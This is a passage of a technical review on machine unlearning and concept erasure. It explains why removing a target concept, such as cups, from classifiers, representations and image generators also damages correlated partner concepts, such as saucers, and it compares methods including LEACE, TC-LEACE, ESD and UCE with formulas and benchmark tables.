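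The damage to a neighbour also depends on the rest of the retain set. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) analyses gradient ascent combined with training on kept data. In its formula, the dot product x_q · x_f becomes x_q · H⁻¹ x_f, where H measures how strongly the kept data are represented in each direction. Overlap therefore has little effect in directions that many kept examples share and a large effect in directions that few share. If cups and saucers overlap because both are round and glazed, keeping plates and bowls in the retain set would limit the damage to saucers when the model forgets cups. If they overlap because both appear in pictures of tea tables, and the retain set has no other such pictures, saucers would be damaged more. The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for neural networks.

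Sometimes no small change to the weights can achieve the required forgetting without raising the loss on the retain set. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition for when this happens, which a developer can check before starting. The extreme case is when the forget set and the retain set are identical.

### Target mismatch

Dolgova and Stich attribute the remaining damage to target mismatch, meaning that unlearning teaches the model to answer differently on the forgotten examples than a model retrained without them would. A classifier that had never trained on cups would still have to label one as something, perhaps "bowl". Teaching the original model to answer "bowl" would be consistent with what it knows about similar objects, but teaching it random answers is not, and the inconsistency spreads to saucers through the representation they share with cups.

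Gradient ascent does not specify a correct answer, so it gives no indication of when to stop. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) calls this the missing targets problem. In its experiments on forgetting some of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, training for too long made the model's outputs for many of those photographs less like the outputs of models retrained without them. The paper proposes estimating the retrained model's outputs and training towards those.

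When the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should do about as well on the forgotten examples as on any other new data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that the probability of the two accuracies differing by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2mε²), where m is the number of forgotten examples. For 1,000 examples and a difference of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%. A method that forces the model to fail on the forget set is therefore almost certainly moving it away from the retrained model.

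### Local Teacher Distillation

Ideally, the unlearned model would answer the forget set as the retrained model does, but getting those answers requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Dolgova and Stich's method, Local Teacher Distillation, approximates them with a small model trained only on kept examples close to the forgotten ones.

1. The program computes the average representation of the forget set and selects the 1,000 kept examples most similar to it.
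2. It trains a small classifier, the teacher, on these examples with their correct labels.
3. The teacher assigns each forgotten example a set of probabilities, such as 60% "chair" and 30% "bed". The program keeps the three highest and rescales them to add up to 100%.
4. The original model trains on all the kept examples with their correct labels, and on the forgotten examples with the teacher's probabilities.

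The last step minimises

Σ_kept CE(correct label, f_θ(x)) + β Σ_forgotten CE(teacher's answer, f_θ(x))

where f_θ(x) is the model's output and CE is cross-entropy, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the desired answer. The researchers set β to 2 in their main tests. The whole procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

### Tests on digits and couches

Dolgova and Stich made a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection forget the digit 9. They used either gradient ascent or random labelling, without further training on images of the other digits, and repeated each experiment ten times. Under both methods, digits whose representations were closer to that of the 9 lost more accuracy relative to a model retrained without the 9. This trend is based on only nine digits. Each image shows a single digit, so the closeness cannot come from digits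 appearing together.

The main experiment used ResNet-56, an image classifier, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers made the model forget half of its training photographs of couches while keeping the other half. The table gives the percentage of photographs each model classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Method | All kept photographs | Kept couches | Forgotten couches | New couches |
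|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labelling | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points over all the kept photographs, but by 33 points on the kept couches. The model still recognised the forgotten couches slightly more often than the kept ones, so the method also failed to separate the two halves of the class. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2025) found a similar pattern when whole classes were removed from image classifiers. Many methods kept average accuracy high but did more damage to the 2%, 5% or 10% of kept images closest to the forgotten class.

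Local Teacher Distillation came closest to retraining on both the kept and the forgotten couches, but not on new ones, where random labelling matched retraining almost exactly. Two errors may have cancelled out. After random labelling, the model still recognised 73% of the forgotten couches, and what it had learned from them probably helped with new ones. The researchers repeated the test on five more classes: oak trees, apples, hamsters, roads and sharks. On new photographs, random labelling came closer to retraining than the local teacher did in four of the six classes, including couches. The local teacher's advantage is therefore least clear for new examples near the forgotten ones, where Proposition 3.3 predicts lasting damage.

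It also weakened when the researchers removed 90% of the couches. Accuracy on the couches left in the retain set was 98.8% after retraining, 75.6% with the local teacher, 68.0% with random labelling and 32.4% with gradient ascent.

The choice of examples for the teacher made a large difference. A teacher trained on the closest kept examples recognised 47.9% of the forgotten couches, close to the retrained model's 47.4%. A teacher trained on randomly chosen examples recognised 0.3%, presumably because so few of those examples were couches. The model unlearned with this second teacher recognised only 20% of the forgotten couches, less than half the retrained model's rate. Its accuracy on the kept couches hardly changed, as expected, since the model trains on them directly.

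An unlearned model can give the same answers as a retrained model but work differently internally. In a follow-up, *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) removed a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training data from ViT-Tiny, a different type of image classifier. They then froze its internal representations and trained a new final layer to identify flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% with the retrained model's representations, 85.5% after Local Teacher Distillation and 75.5% after random labelling. A model could therefore pass a test on the partner concept immediately after unlearning and still have lost features of that concept that matter when someone trains the model further.

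### From similar examples to paired concepts

The three propositions describe linear and logistic models, in which the vectors stay fixed while the weights change. In a deep network, unlearning also changes the vectors. The experiments used image classifiers, but *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that language models also lose more performance on kept examples that are close to the forget set.

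A stronger test of the mechanism would change only the overlap between representations. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same Wikipedia text. Biology articles could update only a small reserved group of weights for a share of training that differed between models. The larger this share, the more the representations of biology separated from those of other topics.

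The researchers then unlearned biology from all six models. With two of the three unlearning methods, the loss on other topics rose about four times as much in the least separated model as in the most separated ones, for the same amount of forgetting. With the third method, it rose only 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. The special training may have changed more than the overlap between representations, but the result supports the view that shared representations cause some of the damage.

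None of these experiments varied how often two concepts appear together. The kept couches were close to the forgotten ones because they were the same kind of object. The argument extends to cups and saucers only if appearing together in captions also brings their representations closer, as it does for word vectors.

The propositions assume that every training example belongs to either the forget set or the retain set, but a photograph of a cup on a saucer shows both the target and its partner. If the developer puts it in the forget set, gradient ascent raises the loss on the whole picture, including the saucer. The model could therefore perform worse on saucers even if its representations of cups and saucers did not overlap at all. Choosing forget examples that show cups without saucers would avoid this direct damage, but not the damage that spreads through shared representations.

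## Whether a correlated concept can be cut out of a representation cleanly

With projection, unlike unlearning, the developer chooses exactly what to remove from the vectors. How cleanly this can work depends on the angle between the directions that represent the two concepts and on how often the concepts appear together.

### Overlapping directions

Suppose a model represents the target concept and its partner as unit vectors, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Ordinary projection removes everything along the target's direction and leaves the partner's vector with √(1 − ρ²) of its length. At a cosine of 0.8, that is 60%.

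An oblique (slanted) projection can remove the direction v completely and leave the direction u unchanged. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that any linear edit that does this must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between u and v. This minimum is 1.7 at a cosine of 0.8 and 7.1 at 0.99, and the edit also magnifies any noise in the stretched vectors. If u and v lie on the same line, no linear edit can remove v and preserve u.

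The researchers tried that last case in 30 small autoencoders that compressed 16 features into four numbers. The target and the partner pointed in opposite directions along one line, although they occurred independently in the data. Removing the line raised the average squared error on the partner from 0.020 to 0.046. When the researchers instead kept the compressed vectors fixed and trained only the target's output towards zero, the partner's error stayed at 0.020, but the vectors still contained the target. After they restored a single number, the output ranked inputs with the target above inputs without it 82% of the time, up from about 50% (chance).

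Association between the concepts causes trouble even when their directions are perpendicular. To see why, we need an exact definition of removal.

### Linear guardedness

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds the results, plus a constant, to get a score. A representation is linearly guarded against a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from it better than making the same guess every time. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when the average vector is the same for cases with the concept and cases without it.

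The first half of the proof assumes that both groups have the same average vector, so every linear classifier gives them the same average score. Because the usual measures of error are convex, a classifier's average error over each group is at least as large as the error at that score. The classifier therefore does no better than one that always outputs that score. The second half assumes that the average vectors differ. Adding a small weight along the difference then improves on the best constant guess, so the representation was not guarded.

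There is an equivalent condition in terms of covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Let E be the vector, and let Z be 1 when the target is present and 0 otherwise. If p is the share of cases with the target, then

Cov(E, Z) = p(1 − p) · (average E with the target − average E without it)

so the averages match exactly when every number in the vector has zero covariance with Z.

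Even if two groups have equal averages, a non-linear classifier could still tell them apart if the vectors for one group were more spread out than those for the other. The guarantee also covers only the data that the developer used to compute the edit, and will hold only approximately on new data.

### LEACE and the smallest change

Many projections produce linear guardedness. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. For a single yes-or-no concept, its formula simplifies to

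r(x) = x − c · ( cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ) / ( cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c )

where μ is the average vector, c is Cov(E, Z), and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vector vary together (this version assumes that Σ has an inverse). The fraction is a single number that indicates how strongly x points to the target. LEACE subtracts that multiple of c.

In a simple example, each of 100 photographs has a vector of two numbers. The first number is 1 if the photograph shows a saucer and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if it shows a cup and 0 if not. The two concepts have perpendicular directions, but 80% of the photographs with a cup also show a saucer, compared with 20% of those without a cup. A developer wants to remove the cup concept from the vectors.

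LEACE sets the second number to 0.5 in every photograph. It also lowers the first number by 0.3 when there is a cup and raises it by 0.3 when there isn't:

| Photograph | How many | Saucer number before | Saucer number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and saucer | 40 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Saucer only | 10 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Cup only | 10 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0.3 |

The average saucer number is now 0.5 both with and without a cup, so the vectors are linearly guarded. LEACE had to change the saucer number because saucers are evidence of cups. If the developer had only blanked out the cup number, a classifier could still have predicted "cup" whenever it detected a saucer and been right 80% of the time.

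The change makes saucers harder to detect in the most common photographs. The gap between "cup and saucer" and "neither" has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, while the gap between "saucer only" and "cup only" has grown to 1.6. A threshold of 0.5 still separates all the saucers in this simplified example, but the noise in real vectors could easily hide a gap of 0.4.

Erasing one concept can do little damage to a correlated one in practice. *LEACE* tests its erasure method on BERT language model vectors for Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Erasing gender lowered the accuracy of predicting profession from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also cut the typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession correctly, from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the difference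 went back up to 0.158.

In another experiment, choosing the smallest change that removes a concept reduced the damage to the model. The researchers removed linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, which makes the smallest change, and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that does not adjust for correlations between features. Removing random directions had no visible effect.

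### Protecting the partner's covariance

LEACE doesn't know which other concepts the developer cares about. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add the partner as a second condition. Their method is called SPLINCE, or SPLICE in an earlier version. Let W be 1 when the partner is present and 0 otherwise, and let E′ be the edited vector. SPLINCE makes the smallest change that satisfies both

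Cov(E′, Z) = 0 and Cov(E′, W) = Cov(E, W).

A solution exists as long as Cov(E, Z) and Cov(E, W) are not parallel. If they were parallel, the projection would have to both delete and preserve the same direction. When they are nearly parallel, the solution requires a lot of stretching, for the reason Samanta and colleagues give.

In the photographs, SPLINCE's saucer number is on the same side of 0.5 as LEACE's but about 1.56 times as far away. A photograph with a cup and a saucer gets 0.81 instead of 0.7, and one with neither gets 0.19 instead of 0.3. This restores the difference between the averages with and without a saucer to its original value of 1. But the four kinds of photograph stay in the same order, and any noise in the saucer number grows by the same factor of about 1.56.

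This is an instance of a theorem in the SPLINCE paper. A linear classifier retrained on the edited vectors, with no penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions after LEACE as after SPLINCE. Both projections delete the same direction and nothing else, so a linear map can convert either set of edited vectors into the other, and retraining can adjust the classifier's weights to compensate for that map. SPLINCE can therefore improve on LEACE only when something prevents this adjustment, such as a penalty on large weights or a later part of the model that stays fixed.

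Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE preserved performance on the main task better than earlier methods on Bias in Bios and on Winobias, a test of whether language models match pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype. These gains show that an existing model can use the partner concept's signal more easily, which is valuable, but the theorem implies that a retrained linear classifier would extract no more information about the partner than it would after LEACE.

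### Why the conflict cannot be avoided

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the distortion in the table does not come from a poor choice of projection. Let π₁ be the share of cases with the target that also have the partner, and π₀ the share of cases without the target that have it. The association is

β = π₁ − π₀

which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the photographs. Now suppose that β is not zero and that a representation is linearly guarded against the target. Take any linear score computed from it.

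1. Guardedness means that the score has the same average with the target as without it.
2. Suppose the score also gives nothing away about the target once we know whether the partner is present. Its average is then some number g₁ whenever the partner is present and some number g₀ whenever it is absent, regardless of the target.
3. With the target, the overall average is g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀). Without the target, it is g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀).
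4. These differ by β(g₁ − g₀), and step 1 requires the difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score carries no average signal about the partner.

A linear score that still distinguishes cases with the partner from cases without it must therefore violate the supposition in step 2. Its average must depend on the target even when the partner's presence is held fixed. In the table, for example, photographs of saucers average 0.7 with a cup and 1.3 without one.

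A developer trying to remove the target must either lose the linear signal for the partner, leave the target detectable among cases with the same partner status, or leave it detectable across all cases. SPLINCE is designed to keep the partner's signal, so it always leaves the target partly detectable among cases with the same partner status.

Stronger erasure doesn't help. Some methods aim to make the edited vector independent of the target, so that even a non-linear classifier can't learn anything about the target from it. The same proof works if we replace the averages with the whole distribution of scores. A score that still carries information about the partner must depend on the target among cases with the same partner status.

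### How much the partner loses

He and colleagues also derive the size of the loss under simplifying assumptions. They measure ranking accuracy, known as AUROC, which is the probability that a random case with the partner gets a higher score than a random case without it. Chance gives 0.5. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in all four groups, and the partner raises the score by Δ standard deviations whether or not the target is present. To equalise the averages, guardedness must lower the score by βΔ whenever the target is present. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, ranking accuracy becomes

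- Φ( (1 − β)Δ / √2 ) for pairs that follow the association, meaning a case with both concepts against a case with neither
- Φ( (1 + β)Δ / √2 ) for the reverse pairs, meaning a case with only the partner against a case with only the target.

With an association of 0.77 and a separation Δ of 2, ranking accuracy without the shift is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92, for every kind of pair. Guardedness lowers the score by 1.54 standard deviations when the target is present. Cases with both concepts then score only 0.46 standard deviations above cases with neither, and accuracy on these pairs falls to about 0.63. Cases with only the kept concept score 3.54 standard deviations above cases with only the target, and accuracy on these pairs rises to about 0.99.

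The gain doesn't make up for the loss, because reverse pairs are rare when the association is strong. If each concept appears in half of all cases, 78% of the comparisons follow the association and about 1% are reverse pairs. Overall accuracy drops from 0.92 to 0.69.

### Removing only what the target adds

As a remedy, He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes only the linear information about the target beyond what the partner's presence already provides. The edited vector can therefore still indicate the target to that extent.

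The program computes the covariance between the vector and the target separately for cases with the partner and cases without it. It then applies the LEACE construction to both covariances together, so it removes up to two directions. Afterwards, among cases with the same partner status, the average vector no longer depends on the target. Fitting requires labels for both concepts, but the developer can apply the resulting single formula to new vectors without labels.

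For the photographs, TC-LEACE leaves the saucer number unchanged at 1 or 0. It replaces the cup number with the share of photographs with the same saucer number that have a cup, which is 0.8 if there is a saucer and 0.2 if there isn't. The vector is then the same for a saucer with a cup as for a saucer alone. A classifier can still guess that a photograph with a saucer probably has a cup, but only because the two usually appear together.

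Removing a concept with TC-LEACE can also remove some of the signal for the concept that usually appears with it. This happens if the directions TC-LEACE removes overlap with the direction that separates cases with and without the second concept.

### Chest X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested the methods on a privacy problem. A hospital wants to share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can train software to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The vectors also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. The tube is the target, and the pneumothorax is its partner.

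The data were 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of the images with a tube, 88% also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without a tube, so the association was 0.77. RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays, produced the vectors. The table gives ranking accuracy on patients whose images the researchers had not used to fit the edits or train the classifiers.

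| Task | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detect tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detect tube among patients with the same diagnosis, selected classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

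The selected classifier is either the linear one or a neural network, whichever did better on a separate set of patients. LEACE made a pneumothorax harder to detect with a linear classifier, and TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of that loss. The tube was about equally detectable after either method.

As the theory predicts, the loss was also larger for patients who had both a pneumothorax and a tube. When a linear classifier compared these patients with patients who had neither, LEACE reduced its ranking accuracy from about 0.95 to 0.61. For patients with an untreated pneumothorax, ranking accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.81. A hospital that used the LEACE vectors with a linear classifier would miss treated cases more often, because the edit makes a tube lower the classifier's score for pneumothorax.

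A neural network could still detect the tube after either edit. Its score on the diagnosis also fell by only 0.021 after LEACE, so most of the information about the diagnosis was still in the vectors. LEACE had put it into a form that a linear classifier can't use well.

A simpler method did worse. It uses every image's tube label to subtract the average difference between images with and without a tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network then detected the tube with an accuracy of 0.944, up from 0.877 on the original vectors.

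Strong associations also make TC-LEACE harder to fit, because it needs examples of the target without the partner. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube and no pneumothorax, and about 100 of those were available for fitting in each round. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the linear classifier detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608), probably because so few examples gave a poor estimate of the direction to remove.

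To cover a range of associations, the researchers also tested 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Smiling and high cheekbones had the strongest association, at 0.684, but most pairs were only weakly associated. The researchers took vectors from four image models and measured the part of the partner's loss that comes from comparing cases with the target to cases without it.

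In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, LEACE reduced linear ranking accuracy on the partner by 0.031 to 0.039 in this way, depending on the model. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss. In the middle third the methods hardly differed, and in the weakest third TC-LEACE did slightly worse, presumably because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes from strongly associated pairs, mainly in one medical dataset.

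The formula for the loss may be more widely useful, since a developer could use it to estimate the damage before erasing anything. On the original CelebA vectors, it explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in how much a linear classifier would lose. On the X-rays, it overestimated the loss, predicting 0.146 when the measured loss was 0.128.

### Non-linear erasure

The LEACE, SPLINCE and TC-LEACE guarantees cover only linear classifiers, and newer methods try to hide the concept from non-linear ones too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests one such method on artificial data in which the target depends on one part of the vector and is independent of the rest. The target stayed undetectable at every strength of dependence. The method preserved the independent parts almost perfectly but removed more of the dependent part as its link to the target grew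 stronger, as one would expect, since that part increasingly carries the same information as the target.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to limit the harm to other concepts without needing to know which ones matter. Their method changes a vector only in directions in which nearby natural vectors vary. In 119 tests on language and image models, their best version removed more of the target than earlier non-linear methods for the same limit on damage to other concepts. Better methods can approach, but not exceed, the maximum amount of other information that can be preserved for a given level of erasure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates this maximum for perfect erasure, but its method needs to know the distribution of the vectors, which may be hard to estimate from little data.

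### From fixed vectors to generators

The incompatibility theorem and the formula for the loss describe classifiers that take fixed vectors as input. They apply to an image generator or a language model only by analogy, because many non-linear layers in these models process the vectors after an edit and may still use information that a linear classifier cannot.

A developer who removes cups from an image generator wants it to stop drawing cups. It does no harm if someone could still infer from the vector for "saucer" that a cup is often nearby, so overall guardedness is stricter than the developer needs. TC-LEACE comes closer to the developer's goal, but it keeps the association by design, and a generator might still use that association to add an unrequested cup. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a generator must lose the ability to draw saucers, and the editing method UCE leaves the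 correlated concept nearly intact in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a separate limit for image generators. They look at the activity in a cross-attention layer when a prompt produces a given concept, and define κ as the share of the target's region of activity that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. If no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε, then the average change in activity for other concepts is at least

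κ(1 − ε) / L

where L measures how sensitive the generated images are to changes in this activity. Unlike He and colleagues' theorem, this bound rests on assumptions about how the network behaves, including that successful erasure must shift the activity for every target prompt by some minimum amount. The researchers support these with measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An edit that acted only on later layers might remove the target without such a shift, much as Samanta and colleagues silenced one output of their autoencoder and left the compressed vector alone.

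The overlap in this study comes mostly from similarity, as between a horse and a donkey. STEREO, an aggressive erasure method, scored 32 for preserving neighbouring concepts when the target was "castle" (estimated κ of 0.27), but only 2 when it was "dog" (κ of 0.89). The overlap doesn't always come from the text encoder. Wang and colleagues found no overlap in the vectors from T5, a text encoder in the image generator FLUX, for any of their five targets, yet erasure in FLUX still damaged neighbouring concepts more than others. Separating two concepts cleanly in the text vectors may therefore not be enough to keep them separate in the images.

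## What happens to the partner in image generators

Most of the direct evidence on paired concepts in image generators comes from EraseBench, a benchmark that Amara and colleagues built to test what else is damaged when a concept is erased. It compares five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of them, ESD and UCE, removed paired targets about equally well but damaged the partner to very different degrees, possibly because they work differently.

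### ESD trains the prediction away from the target

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. It requires only the name of the target, such as "cup", and no images. The aim is a model that generates each image x with a probability proportional to

P(x) / P(c | x)^η

where P(x) is the image's probability under the original model, P(c | x) is the probability that the description c fits the image, and η sets the strength of the erasure. An image that clearly shows a cup has a high P(c | x), so dividing by it makes the image rarer.

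A diffusion model does not compute these probabilities, but its noise predictions indicate how to change an image to make it more probable. Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule to P(c | x) and differentiating turns the aim into a new noise prediction for the model to learn:

ε_θ(z_t | c) ← ε₀(z_t) − η [ ε₀(z_t | c) − ε₀(z_t) ]

Here ε₀ is the original model's prediction, and ε₀(z_t) is its prediction without a prompt. The difference in brackets is what the word "cup" adds. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "cup", the word adds 0.3. With η = 1, ESD trains the model to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for "cup".

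Each training step has four parts:

1. The model under training generates a partly denoised image from the prompt "cup".
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without.
3. The program combines the two predictions with the formula above.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the new model's prediction for "cup" moves closer to the result.

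Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps for each erasure.

The difference in brackets contains everything the prompt adds to the picture. If the original model usually draws a saucer under the cup, ESD may train against the saucer too. Gandikota and colleagues saw something similar when they erased "church". The edited model tended to leave out the crosses but keep the buildings, and a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the images, down from 74% before the edit.

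Developers can choose which weights ESD changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which respond to the words of the prompt. ESD-u changes the other layers, which help draw an object whether or not the prompt names it. When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed aspects of it from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x had little effect on those pictures. They recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity, which can appear without anyone asking for it.

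Stronger erasure does more damage to other concepts. In a test that erased nudity with ESD-u, setting the strength η to 1 removed 83% of the nudity and lowered recognition of ten kinds of everyday object by 7%. Setting η to 10 removed 92% of the nudity and lowered recognition by 34%.

### UCE solves for new weights

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, changes the cross-attention matrices that turn each word's vector into a key and a value. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, give the new matrix W as the one that minimises

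Σ_E ‖ W c_i − W_old c_i* ‖² + Σ_P ‖ W c_j − W_old c_j ‖²

where W_old is the original matrix. The first sum runs over the concepts to erase. It makes each target's vector c_i produce the output that a substitute c_i* used to produce. The substitute, often called an anchor, can be a broader concept such as "art" for a painter's style, or an empty prompt. The second sum runs over the concepts to preserve and keeps their outputs unchanged.

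Both sums are squared errors of a linear function, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

W = ( Σ_E W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ ) ( Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ )⁻¹

If the two sums contain few concepts, the second matrix may have no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) gives a version of UCE with a third term that guarantees an inverse. TIME, an earlier editing method, does this with the term λ‖W − W_old‖², which penalises every change to the weights.

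Suppose the vectors for "cup" and "saucer" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, and a developer uses this penalty with λ = 0.1 to erase "cup" while preserving nothing. The output for "cup" moves 91% of the way to the substitute's output. The output for "saucer" moves in the same direction, by 73% of the distance between the original "cup" output and the substitute's.

If the developer adds "saucer" to the preserved concepts, the change to "saucer" shrinks to 14% of that distance. But "cup" then moves only 81% of the way, so more of that concept remains. The closer the two vectors are, the worse this trade-off becomes.

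In the first tests of UCE, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time, without preserving any others. On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while recognition of the other nine rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. After ESD-u, recognition was 12.6% for the erased class and 63.2% for the others. This test could not show damage to a close partner, because the ten classes, which include golf balls, parachutes, French horns and a fish called the tench, seldom appear together or look alike.

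### Receler, MACE and AdvUnlearn

Receler inserts small "eraser" layers after each cross-attention layer. It trains them on adversarial prompts, automatically constructed to bring the target concept back, and uses attention maps to confine the erasure to the part of the image where that concept would appear.

For each target, MACE trains a small set of extra weights that reduces the model's attention to that target. It then merges all these sets into the cross-attention matrices using a formula similar to UCE's.

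AdvUnlearn alternates between searching for adversarial prompts and training against them with ESD's objective, while a retain set of ordinary prompts protects general quality. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) notes that AdvUnlearn resists adversarial prompts best when it changes the text encoder instead of the noise predictor.

### Pairs, prompts and scoring

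Amara and colleagues used language models and ImageNet's categories to find related concepts. People then checked the candidates and discarded those that existing generators could not draw reliably. For what the benchmark calls "binomial" relations, the researchers erased the first concept in a pair and tested the second. The everyday pairs are:

- cat and dog
- needle and thread
- lock and key
- sun and moon
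- camera and film
- cup and saucer
- pen and pencil.

Other pairs involve sensitive subjects: Christian cross and church, protest and riot, blood and veins, and cigarette and lungs. The reported averages cover ten pairs.

Gemini Flash, a language model from Google, wrote more than ten prompts for each concept, ranging from "A cat." to a detailed scene. The generator produced ten images per prompt, each from different starting noise. CLIP then classified the images.

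The researchers erased each target using each method's default or best reported settings. They kept the default retain sets and used an empty prompt wherever a method needed a substitute. The table gives the average percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the concept.

| Version of the model | Target | Synonym of the target | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| UCE | about 19 | 31.4 | 86.1 |
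| MACE | 11.3 | 28.9 | 70.7 |
| ESD | about 21 | 41.3 | 70.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 9.3 | 27.6 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 10.3 | 12.6 | 57.5 |

The two approximate figures follow from the harmonic means that Amara and colleagues report, which combine each method's three scores. The synonym column is a rough guide because some of the "synonyms" are loose, such as "viewfinder" for "camera" and "pin" for "needle".

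With UCE, the partner dropped only 2.4 points, well within the reported uncertainty of about ±4 points. With ESD, it dropped 17.9 points, although ESD removed the target no more thoroughly than UCE. The other three methods left about half as much of the target as UCE and ESD did, so some of their damage to the partner may come from removing the target more thoroughly. But MACE removed more of the target than ESD did, with the same loss of the partner.

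Amara and colleagues suggest that UCE preserves related concepts better because it does not rely on adversarial training. That may help explain the results for Receler and AdvUnlearn, but ESD uses no adversarial prompts either. Another possible reason, based on the formulas, is that ESD moves the concept further. UCE moves "cup" to the output for an empty prompt, while ESD with η = 1 continues the same distance past the unprompted prediction. If part of each change spreads to related concepts, the longer move should do more damage, as the tests with larger values of η also suggest. Nobody has tested this explanation on paired concepts.

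### Moons, keys and saucers

Amara and colleagues give separate results for three partners, again as the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the concept.

| Version of the model | Moon (after erasing "sun") | Key (after erasing "lock") | Saucer (after erasing "cup") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 98 | 87 |
| UCE | 70 | 83 | 80 |
| ESD | 62 | 59 | 79 |
| AdvUnlearn | 56 | 72 | 68 |
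| MACE | 51 | 50 | 74 |
| Receler | 36 | 30 | 80 |

Losses varied widely between pairs. With UCE, these three partners lost about 8 points on average, more than three times the average of 2.4 points over all the pairs. The remaining partners must therefore have stayed about the same or improved. A developer who relied on the overall average would not expect the 15-point loss on keys.

The ranking of the methods also changes. Receler was the worst for keys and moons, but it preserved saucers as well as UCE did. That result gives no sign of the extra damage one might expect from adversarial training, given that a prompt for a saucer could easily bring back the cup.

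Keys are the best evidence in EraseBench that erasing one concept can damage another that doesn't look like it. Keys don't look much like locks, yet their score fell by 15 to 68 points. Saucers don't look much like cups either, but lost only 7 to 19 points, so an association between two objects does not determine the size of the loss.

CLIP recognises objects less reliably without the objects that usually appear beside them, so some of the apparent loss may be the classifier's error. A saucer with no cup on it is what the developer wants, but CLIP might be less likely to recognise it.

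### Similar and unrelated concepts

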